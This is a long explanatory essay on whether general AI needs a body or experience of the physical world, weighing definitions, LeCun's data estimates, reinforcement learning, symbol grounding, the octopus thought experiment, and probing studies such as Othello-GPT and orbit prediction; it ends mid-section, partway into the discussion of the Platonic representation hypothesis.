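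Their alternative target, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they cannot. They measure progress by how fast the system learns new skills. This answers less of Spiegel's argument than it seems to, because people can sweep floors, so a superhuman adaptable intelligence must be able to learn to sweep them. The definition still includes physical tasks, and the only concession is that the system may learn them on demand.

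The paper also argues that specialists will beat generalists, with the slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. It cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. It adds that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves nothing for each. But the theorem's average includes problems in which past data don't help predict the future, and real problems have much more in common than those do. The energy argument assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the next. If it does help, the system spends energy on learning the shared part only once. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 are also a problem for the slogan, since they came from general models, not from specialists like AlphaProof.

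A different reply is that intelligence is mastery of whatever environment an agent has. In Brain Inspired's *BI 159 Chris Summerfield*, a podcast interview, the host suggests that definitions of intelligence should apply only to the agent's own set of problems, and his guest, the Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, agrees. Summerfield cites the primatologist Frans de Waal, who argued that people underrate animals because animals are not clever in human ways, and he thinks people often judge AI the same way. An agent that never goes to dinner parties has no reason to understand them. This definition works well for judging whether a system is intelligent, but less well for judging whether it is general, because by this standard Deep Blue had mastered its entire environment.

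### Managing the chefs

A system could also get physical tasks done by directing people. Suppose an AI runs every restaurant kitchen in a city, planning the menus, ordering the food and directing the chefs, but never cooking anything itself. Whether a good meal shows that the AI can cook depends on how much the people it directs already know. If it asks experienced chefs for an omelette, they supply the skill and the AI only manages them, as with the café's barista. If it instead watches through a camera and talks a complete novice through making a good omelette, the knowledge of when eggs are about to set must have come from the AI.

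Researchers could test this fairly by putting similar novices in the same kitchen, with and without the AI's instructions, and crediting the AI with the difference. The result would probably vary a lot between tasks, because spoken instructions are slow, and this matters far more when a glass is falling off the counter than when someone is making a stew. Even a novice has some twenty years of practice at gripping things and moving around furniture, and the AI benefits from these skills without having to learn them.

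A robot cook has no such practice for an AI to draw on, so if the AI directs it successfully, the skill must be in the AI, the robot's own controller or both. Engineers might have trained the controller on physical tasks and the AI on text alone. The part that plans would then never have learned from the natural world, but the system as a whole would have. Delegation is therefore a good answer to the claim that every part of a general system needs a body, but not to the claim that physical learning has to happen somewhere. Delegating to people also has an economic limit, because the AI cannot produce more meals than those people can cook.

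### Designs that fit the problem

Summerfield told Brain Inspired that there is no right way to build AI, only solutions to particular problems, and that people who seem to disagree about the method often disagree about what they are trying to build. Every learning system has inductive biases, assumptions that make it favour some patterns over others before it receives any data. These assumptions should be tailored to the job if a network will do only one, but must be looser if it has to do many. The natural world is endlessly varied but has regularities, and Summerfield observes that successful assumptions tend to reflect them.

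His example is memory. Time runs forwards, so it helps to remember the past. Recent events usually matter more than distant ones, but an old piece of information can suddenly become relevant again. A useful memory therefore works over two time scales. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from the 1990s, does this by updating a store c at each step t and producing an output h:

c(t) = f × c(t − 1) + i × g

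h(t) = o × tanh(c(t))

Here g is new information, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every step. They set, respectively, how much of the store to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the store to release. If f stays at 0.99, about 37% of an item remains after 100 steps. If f stays at 0.5, less than 0.1% remains after ten. When o is near 0, the network can hold an item without letting it affect the output, and release it later.

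But fitting the natural world is different from learning in it. The designers of the LSTM built its two time scales into the network before it had seen any data. Engineers then used it heavily for language, where a verb may depend on a subject twenty words earlier, so the assumption suits text as well as it suits physical events. Spiegel writes in The Gradient that the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, led nearly everyone to abandon recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. He attributes the transformer's success to an assumption about relationships between distant symbols in a sentence, which would mean that the most successful assumption of recent years came from text.

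Summerfield's argument also counts against copying humans. He says early researchers picked something people could do, such as proving theorems or playing chess, and tried to build a machine that did it. When researchers moved on to more natural settings, they kept copying people, and the goal became to recreate a human in the natural world. He finds this goal odd because there are already 8 billion humans. If human intelligence depends on how people move and on their social lives, a system with a different body and no social life will have a different kind of intelligence. And if the design should follow from the problem, there is no obvious reason for a system that checks contracts to start in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

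Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues in a statement appended to the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues that AI agents should still think as much like people as possible. Otherwise, he argues, people and agents will misunderstand each other even when they speak the same language, because people anticipate each other through a shared biology, a shared form and many shared experiences. Summerfield could accept this by treating the ability to work well with people as one more design requirement. Minai's argument is a good reason to make some systems humanlike, but it does not show that only humanlike systems can be general.

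### Every agreed example has a body

Brooks and another roboticist, Hans Moravec, pointed out that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce animals that could see, move and survive so well, while abstract reasoning appeared only very recently. They inferred that reasoning was a thin layer on top of perception and movement, so Brooks started with those abilities in his robots. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) call for embodied AI in *Position* and observe more simply, as Fellous and colleagues do, that all known forms of intelligence have bodies.

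Moravec's paradox fits poorly with the evolutionary version of the argument. If reasoning had to rest on physical skill, machines should not have been able to reason first, yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess while a person moved its pieces. The paradox is good evidence that physical skills are hard to engineer, but it doesn't show that they must come before reasoning.

The simpler version gives no more reason to think that intelligence requires a body than that it requires anything else the known examples share, such as DNA. *What General Intelligence Requires* describes human intelligence as a sample of one and examines whether each candidate requirement is something any general intelligence would need or something humans merely happen to have. On the body, Ma and Narayanan answer that survival provides a difficult, long-lasting goal in a rich and changing environment, and that an equally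 demanding digital environment could provide the same. Nobody has built a digital environment that rich, so their answer is also untested.

Comparing the known examples with each other is a little more informative. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) think that people needed language, invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness to produce symphonies and scientific theories. They find all of these in other animals except complex language. Crows and chimpanzees have bodies and make tools, but they have no science. A body therefore cannot explain the difference between humans and crows, though both might still need one. Pothos and Widdows believe that humans do, and they attribute the current limits of chatbots to the lack of a body and, apparently, of awareness. Yet chatbots seem to have complex language, the one ingredient that Pothos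 and Widdows find only in humans.

Paolo and colleagues have better evidence than a list of clever animals in a controlled experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten could move and control the carousel while the other could only watch, and both received the same visual input. Only the active kitten developed normal vision. This suggests that watching cannot replace acting, at least in a kitten's visual development. It is uncertain how far this applies to machines, because a kitten's brain evolved to develop while the kitten moves about, and a network that learns from video has no such history.

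How much of a body the argument requires is also unclear. Paolo and colleagues count anything as embodied if it perceives, interacts with and learns from its environment. Their examples include an intelligent router that manages traffic in a telecommunications network. They also place the systems that choose posts for social media users closer to embodiment than language models, because those systems learn from how people respond. If a router counts as embodied, so does the online agent that Ma and Narayanan imagine, and embodiment then has little to do with the natural world.

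The argument also depends partly on the word "agreed". If someone proposes a language model as a general intelligence without a body, critics will reply that the example is disputed, so no machine can count as a counterexample until people have already settled the dispute. Fellous and colleagues suggest that language models may show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. Similarly, Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), a post from a robotics laboratory, compares language models to very sophisticated calculators for words. To be useful, the distinction between simulated and actual intelligence needs a test on which the two would score differently. If that test is a physical task, the dispute returns to Spiegel's floor.

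### How much a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks and a co-author of the paper on specialisation, has an argument about the quantity of data. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, recorded an early version. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres, and LeCun allowed 10 bytes a second for each fibre. The total is

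16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun assumed that the largest language models were trained on 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child's total is about 58 times as large, which he rounded to 50.

By July 2026 the gap had almost disappeared. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports a talk in Paris in which LeCun put both all the text on the internet and the child's visual data at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The figure for text had risen fivefold, partly because there was more text to count. The time a person would need to read it had gone from 170,000 years to 400,000. The child's figure had fallen to about a tenth of its earlier value because LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 1 byte a second instead of 10. Other estimates put the total flow from the eyes to the brain at only 1 to 10 megabits a second.

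| Flow from both eyes | Child's total by age four | Compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes a second per fibre | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 58 times | 12 times |
| 1 byte a second per fibre | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 megabits a second in all | 7.2 × 10¹³ bytes | 3.6 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 megabit a second in all | 7.2 × 10¹² bytes | 0.4 times | 0.07 times |

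Depending on the assumptions, the child has received from about one-fourteenth to 58 times as much data as there is text.

Bytes are a poor unit for this comparison because what a child sees is very repetitive. At 1 byte a second per fibre, a minute of looking at a bedroom wall comes to 120 million bytes, and the child learns almost nothing from them. Video usually compresses much further than text. If a good compression program shrank the text to an eighth of its size and the visual data to a hundredth (these ratios are invented), 10¹⁴ bytes of each would become 1.25 × 10¹³ bytes of text and 10¹² bytes of visual data. There would then be 12.5 times as much text as visual data.

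LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text but replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because the system learns by predicting some parts of its data from other parts, without human labels. He is right that some redundancy is essential. Random static does not compress at all, and a system would learn nothing from it, because no part of it predicts any other. But four years of video of a wall would be extremely redundant and nearly as useless. The data's value for learning depends on how many different regularities they contain, which neither their raw size nor their compressed size measures.

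LeCun's own method throws away much of what his sum counts. A system that tries to predict every pixel of the next video frame does badly, because so much of the detail is unpredictable. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a faint half-ball on each side. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this by using an encoder E, a network that turns a frame into a shorter, abstract description. A second network, the predictor P, starts from the description of a frame x and predicts the description of a later frame y. Training reduces the error

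‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can describe the falling bottle and leave out the individual droplets when it lands. An encoder that gave every frame the same description would also reduce the prediction error to zero, so JEPA systems need a safeguard against that. If the useful part of a video is the encoder's much shorter description, the comparison with text should use the size of that description.

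Counting words gives the opposite result, with a language model receiving far more data than a child. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, more than 8,000 for each of the child's words. Vision may help make up for the missing language, but children also have brains shaped by evolution and adults who answer them. Children born blind receive none of the visual data in LeCun's sum and still learn to talk and reason.

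LeCun's better evidence is what machines cannot do. In Paris he said that there were still no domestic robots or cars that could drive themselves anywhere, and that no machine could manage what a house cat can. Text might contain plenty of information but lack the kind these tasks need. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to found AMI, a company that builds world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. He says its video models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen, though Tech Times reports that recent papers from his own circle found current world models brittle. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limitations in language models.

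### Learning from consequences

LeCun's argument requires the child only to watch, but Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, want systems that act. They expect AI systems to generate far more data through their own experience than people have written. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. A system that acts can discover where people are wrong by observing the results, which is hard for a system that only imitates them.

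In his lecture slides, Sutton sets out four steps by which AI has moved towards experience. First, a system becomes an agent, meaning that it has experience. Second, its goals take the form of reward, and third, it works out its current situation from its past experience. Fourth, its knowledge consists of predictions about future experience. On this view, knowing that a cup is full means being able to predict what will happen if someone tips it. The advantage is that the system can check its own knowledge without waiting for a person to mark the answer.

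None of these steps requires the natural world. AlphaProof, for example, gained its experience from a proof checker. Developers of language models already use reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, so they have accepted part of the argument without building robots.

Sutton's newest project comes closer to requiring the natural world. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world is therefore always approximate and needs continual correction. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, no simulated kitchen can fully replace real ones. But the internet and the stock market are also far more complex than any agent that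 works in them. The hypothesis is a reason not to learn just once from a fixed set of data, but an agent without a body could also keep learning. Sutton also says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, presumably as a loose estimate.

Silver has started a company too. Its stated aim is to build a superintelligence that learns endlessly and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. This again leaves open whether the system will need a body.

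### What "general" has to include

Some researchers, including Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), think that general intelligence has already arrived. Their comment in the journal *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, informally defines a general intelligence as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Its opening, which Briefly reproduces under the same title, cites a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. It also cites gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solutions to problems from PhD exams.

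Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment by Chen and colleagues, which calls it anthropocentric to require a body for intelligence. They argue that people would consider an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, and a brain in a vat too. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. Hawking is a good example of someone using intelligence with very little movement, but he had a healthy body until he was about twenty, so his case cannot show that anyone could acquire intelligence that way.

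Philosophers commenting at Daily Nous found other gaps. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues measure AI against what humans can do, yet call it bias to include human tasks that involve movement. The radio alien might be intelligent and still not meet their definition of general intelligence. Will Conner added that the serious case for embodiment rests on the need for feedback from an environment, not on anything special about human bodies. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same, and suggests that the question itself may be the larger problem.

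Current language models fail the definition if controlling a hand counts as a "cognitive" task, but they may pass if it doesn't. Goldfeder and colleagues also object to the word "cognitive" in a definition by Hassabis, because it seems to leave out walking. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence, saying it is too far removed from most discussion of AI. Goldfeder and colleagues defended that view in the same month.

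In another of the statements collected by Fellous and colleagues, Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, describes how the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" has also changed over time. In the 2000s, it meant a machine that could learn new tasks and transfer knowledge between domains as humans do. By the 2020s, it meant a system that could do most economically valuable work. Kanan predicts that researchers will replace the term with separate ones for automating the economy and for humanlike thought, and he expects only humanlike thought to require some form of embodiment.

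Each of the arguments supports a different part of the case for the natural world:

| Argument | Competence claim | Training claim | Embodiment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks belong in the definition | Yes, for anyone who accepts the definition | No | No |
| Designs succeed by matching the world | No | Weakly, since engineers can build the match in by hand | No |
| Every agreed example has a body | No | Weakly | Weakly, with some help from the kittens |
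| A child sees more data than text contains | No | Somewhat, though the sum itself adds little | No, since watching is enough |
| Systems learn best from their own actions | No | Only if digital environments are too poor | Only if digital environments are too poor |

To find out how much of the dispute is about the word "general", one could ask instead whether a model trained on text and images can learn to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, and how long the learning takes. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test. Spiegel need not disagree with Chen and colleagues about the answer. Both sides could accept that a language model writes well about sweeping and cannot sweep, but they differ over which of these facts should decide whether the model is general. LeCun's disagreement with the developers of language models does not depend on the definition. He predicts that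 larger language models will not lead to machines with the physical abilities of a child or a cat, and a robot that acquired those abilities mainly from text would prove him wrong.

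## How much about the physical world can be learned from text?

The argument that text can never be enough is older than language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads the learner only to more unfamiliar characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually learn Chinese this way, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. Harnad thought this would be impossible for someone with no first language, and he thought a computer working only with symbols was in the same position.

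Harnad had in mind the rule-based programs of his day, which handled symbols purely by their shape. Their output meant something to readers only because the readers already knew what the words stood for. Adding definitions would only have given the programs more symbols. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to the senses instead. A system would first store copies of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors, which would let it judge how alike two horses look. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from mules, and attach the word "horse" to those features. Once it had learned "stripes" in the same way, it could learn "zebra" from a sentence saying that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

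A learner therefore doesn't need to see everything it can talk about. In *Vector Grounding?*, a later exchange about ChatGPT, Harnad cites his group's finding that about 1,000 grounded words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. He insists that those 1,000 have to be learned by recognising and handling the things they name. If Harnad is right, text could still supply nearly all the vocabulary of a system that had learned those first words some other way.

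### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar argument about neural language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, which is usually about something outside language. A model trained on text receives only the expressions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes Bender and Koller's thought experiment as an update of Harnad's problem for statistical models rather than rule-based programs.

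Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well, since the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks B for suggestions. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot help.

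Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Within a few years, models trained mainly on text, including the one behind the first version of ChatGPT, could give sensible advice about both bears and catapults. The story's prediction about which questions would expose such a model was therefore wrong.

Bender and Koller also argued that the amount of text makes no difference, because text doesn't contain the connection between words and things. They proposed a purer test, in which engineers train a model on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures, then show it a photograph and ask how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller admitted that the test is unfair and said this was their point, since the task is impossible only because the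 training data don't connect the words to the pictures.

### Where the patterns in text come from

The octopus is at a disadvantage because it has heard only two people. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) agrees that it could not generalise beyond their conversations, but considers an octopus that had also spent twenty years listening to the transatlantic internet cable. That octopus would have come across many accounts of bears and catapults. The people who wrote them live in the world, so some of the patterns in their writing come from the world. For example, people tend to mention umbrellas when they write about rain because umbrellas keep rain off.

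In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein compare a capable reader to a scientist who works out microscopic processes from their visible effects. The reader sees only text but can form hypotheses about what produced it. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, asks students how the octopus might use the tides, which it can feel, to work out which words are about tides. It then asks whether constants such as π could serve the same purpose without any shared experience. π is a good candidate because its value doesn't depend on units. According to the materials, the octopus also needs a preference for simple theories, because otherwise an almost unlimited number of interpretations would fit the messages.

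Suppose the octopus reads that towns A and B are 3 hours apart by road, B and C are 4 hours apart, and A and C are 5 hours apart. If travel is equally fast and direct everywhere, the towns form a right-angled triangle. Given the distances between hundreds of towns, the octopus could draw an accurate map. But it could not tell from the distances which way up the map goes, whether it is a mirror image, or which real place is A. Someone could work out all three by visiting any three towns that are not in a straight line. Text could therefore supply much of the structure without connecting it to real things, and a little experience could then connect all of it at once.

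Philosophers still disagree about whether what a system learns from text means anything before the system can sense or act in the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière restate Harnad's symbol grounding problem for neural networks. They argue that some language models, especially those fine-tuned with human feedback, already have the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires, and that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Harnad replied that a system's word "apple" is directly grounded only if the system can recognise and handle apples.

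Ma and Narayanan hold that intelligence needs grounding but not a body, and they do not take a side on whether text alone can provide that grounding. They think a model can predict text without grounding, but an agent with goals needs it to tell good outcomes from bad ones. The competence claim depends less on what the map means than on whether it is accurate and whether the system can use it. Researchers can investigate both by looking inside the networks.

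### How a probe works

When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. To find out whether these numbers contain some fact, such as whether a square on a game board is empty, researchers train a much simpler program called a probe to work out the fact from them. A linear probe calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and answers yes if the score is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, using inputs for which the researchers know the answer, while the network itself stays fixed. Suppose there are only two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is −0.5. If the layer produces 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 1.1 and the answer is yes. If it produces 0.1 and 0.6, the score is −0.9 and the answer is no.

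If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the information is present in the layer, but the network may not use it. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks themselves, can find information that a linear probe misses, but they may also compute some of what researchers want to attribute to the larger network. To check for these problems, researchers can run the same kind of probe on an untrained network, where it should do much worse. They can also alter the numbers in the layer and see whether the network's output changes as it should.

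### Othello from lists of moves

Kenneth Li and colleagues used both checks in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on 20 million games of Othello that a computer generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each game was a list of squares, such as D3 followed by C5, and the training data contained no board and no rules. The model learned to predict the next move, and its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 times. The researchers then trained the model again without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It did almost as well when tested on those missing games, so it had not simply memorised games.

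The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A non-linear probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with a story. While you play Othello indoors, a bird outside hears the moves and starts calling out next moves, which are nearly always legal. You go outside and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board exactly. The obvious next step is to swap a seed and see whether the bird's calls change.

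Li and colleagues did the equivalent by adjusting the numbers inside the network until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the model used its representation of the board to choose moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the research with seven language models and found that all seven learned very similar features of the board.

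Spiegel, writing in The Gradient, doubts that we can learn much about ordinary language from this. He points out that Othello-GPT also learned rules of thumb that do not hold in every game, such as treating B4 as empty if nobody played there before A4 was played. He also objects that descriptions do not determine the state of the world the way Othello moves determine the state of the board. That is true, but photographs do not either, since a photograph of a kitchen does not show what is inside the cupboards. Any learner, including a person standing in the kitchen, has to infer what it cannot observe.

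Spiegel suspects that language models avoid the need for a world model by learning extremely detailed rules about words. For example, "the fridge is in the apple" is grammatical but absurd. A model could reject it without representing size, by learning a rule that "fridge" does not go inside "apple". But a vocabulary of 10,000 nouns has about 100 million ordered pairs, while a rough size for each noun takes only 10,000 numbers. A model with limited capacity would therefore often do better to learn the sizes. Whether it does depends on its design and training, and an experiment with planets shows that it may not.

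### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. He could predict their positions very accurately, but he could not derive the ellipses from a more general law. Isaac Newton later did so with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

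F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that could predict orbits as Kepler did had also learned what Newton added.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in these sequences, which totaled 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

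Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. It predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 × m₁. A comparison system with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

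The comparison makes the second system look somewhat better than it should. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could learn very little about it from positions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also left out distance, which the transformer could have calculated from the positions it was given.

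The team also devised a more general test, which they tried on Othello. They randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board position, trained a model on a few examples and checked what it predicted for new games. A model that relied on the board would give the same answer for two lists of moves that led to the same position, and often different answers for lists that led to different positions. A perfect score on either measure is 1. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike, about the same as an untrained one. It scored 0.62 for telling different positions apart, below the untrained one's 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the transformer rely on the board in new tasks.

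When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the whole board, its boards often contained mistakes but still had the correct set of legal moves. In the paper's words, the models had learned "enough of" the board for the task, and they tended not to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier probes, because a network can contain information about the board without relying on it when it learns something new. Failing to use that information is still a serious weakness in a candidate for general intelligence, which has to learn new tasks. Models that did better on the test also learned new questions about the board more easily, such as which player had more discs.

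Some designs do better than others. In a simpler task, tracking a position on a line of five places, an LSTM scored 0.78 for treating identical positions alike, while a transformer scored 0.48. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigated why the orbit transformer had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins, which the transformer treated as separate tokens. When a transformer predicted continuous coordinates and trained on slightly noisy data, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When it was also limited to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of forces. This makes sense because two recent positions are enough to estimate a planet's position and velocity, whereas a long history lets the model continue the curve without any physics. Prediction can therefore lead to the right law, although here the researchers knew which law they wanted and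 could adjust the design until it appeared.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Brooks held that a robot needs no internal model because "the world is its own best model". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit to this approach. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned a model of that environment, and anyone who can observe how the agent acts on different goals can extract the model.

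The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent must have at least two possible actions and be able to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what happens after each action must not change over time. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps that the agent has to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is δ, relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and P̂ the estimate extracted from the agent. Then

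|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps.

The proof works by inferring probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot is about to push a sticking door 100 times and must bet in advance on whether the door will open more than k times. If k is very low, a competent robot bets that it will, and if k is very high, it bets that it won't. If the robot switches its bet at around k = 30, the door probably opens on about 30% of pushes. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a complete model.

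Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. They may know which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely it is, and Richens and colleagues proved that these agents' choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Brooks's robots, which mostly reacted to what was in front of them, may fall under this exception. A kitchen also doesn't meet the proof's conditions, because it is not fully visible and changes over time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, and shows that goals combining two different subgoals are enough for the result to hold. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues extracted fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

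The theorem holds however engineers trained the agent, so the agent's model could come from a body, videos, a simulator or text. An agent trained on text will fail in kitchens if text contains too little about them, but the theorem does not determine whether text contains too little. The result therefore supports the view that competence in the natural world requires a model of that world, but leaves the training claim and the embodiment claim open.

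The theorem is also compatible with the orbit experiment. Richens and colleagues count anything that predicts what will happen next after each action as a world model. The orbit transformer came close to this, although it had no actions to choose from. Vafa and colleagues also require a system to treat situations alike when the underlying masses, positions and velocities are alike. A system can predict one kind of event extremely well without meeting that standard.

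### Colour, place and touch

Language models can learn something from text about how colours relate to each other. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes an experiment in which Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three models trained only on text. They compared the resulting patterns of activity with a standard system of colour coordinates, in which similar colours are close together. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity, and the match was modest but statistically significant. People born blind also learn a good deal about how colours relate to each other from what others say.

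The results for places and dates are clearer. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the names of landmarks and events to the language models Llama 2 and Pythia, and linear probes could estimate where the landmarks were and when the events happened. Activity along certain directions followed the order of time, so the activity for an event in 1900 fell between the activity for events in 1800 and 2000. The result resembles the octopus's map, except that the distances came from an enormous amount of text that was rarely about distance.

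Williams warns against concluding too quickly that the models represent colours or places. Such correspondences are easy to find, and some are coincidences. Others may reflect patterns in how people use words, which in turn reflect the world. Williams would count a correspondence as a representation only if the system uses it in a way that explains its success at some task. For example, researchers think rats plan routes using cells that correspond to places. For engineers who want a system to plan routes, however, it hardly matters whether its map came from word use, as long as the routes are right.

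Touch and movement are much harder to recover from text. Qihui Xu and colleagues, writing in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The models agreed with people most on ratings that had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or familiar something is. They agreed less on how much people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste or smell, and least on how much people experience it through actions with parts of the body such as the hands and feet. Models that had also trained on images did better on ratings related to vision. The ranking is consistent with text conveying movement poorly, but the study used models from before 2025, and a questionnaire about hands is only an indirect measure of what a system knows about using them.

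### Matching words and pictures without captions

Bender and Koller thought that no model could connect words with photographs if nothing in its training showed which went together. Some translation systems, however, learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences. Bender and Koller acknowledged that their conclusion would be in doubt if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones. The systems rely on similarities between the languages. If "dog" is close to "cat" and far from "tax" in English, the corresponding French words probably have a similar arrangement, so a program can match words by aligning the two arrangements. The same method could match text with pictures if models of each arranged things alike.

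In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In this analogy, text and images are two kinds of shadow cast by the same reality.

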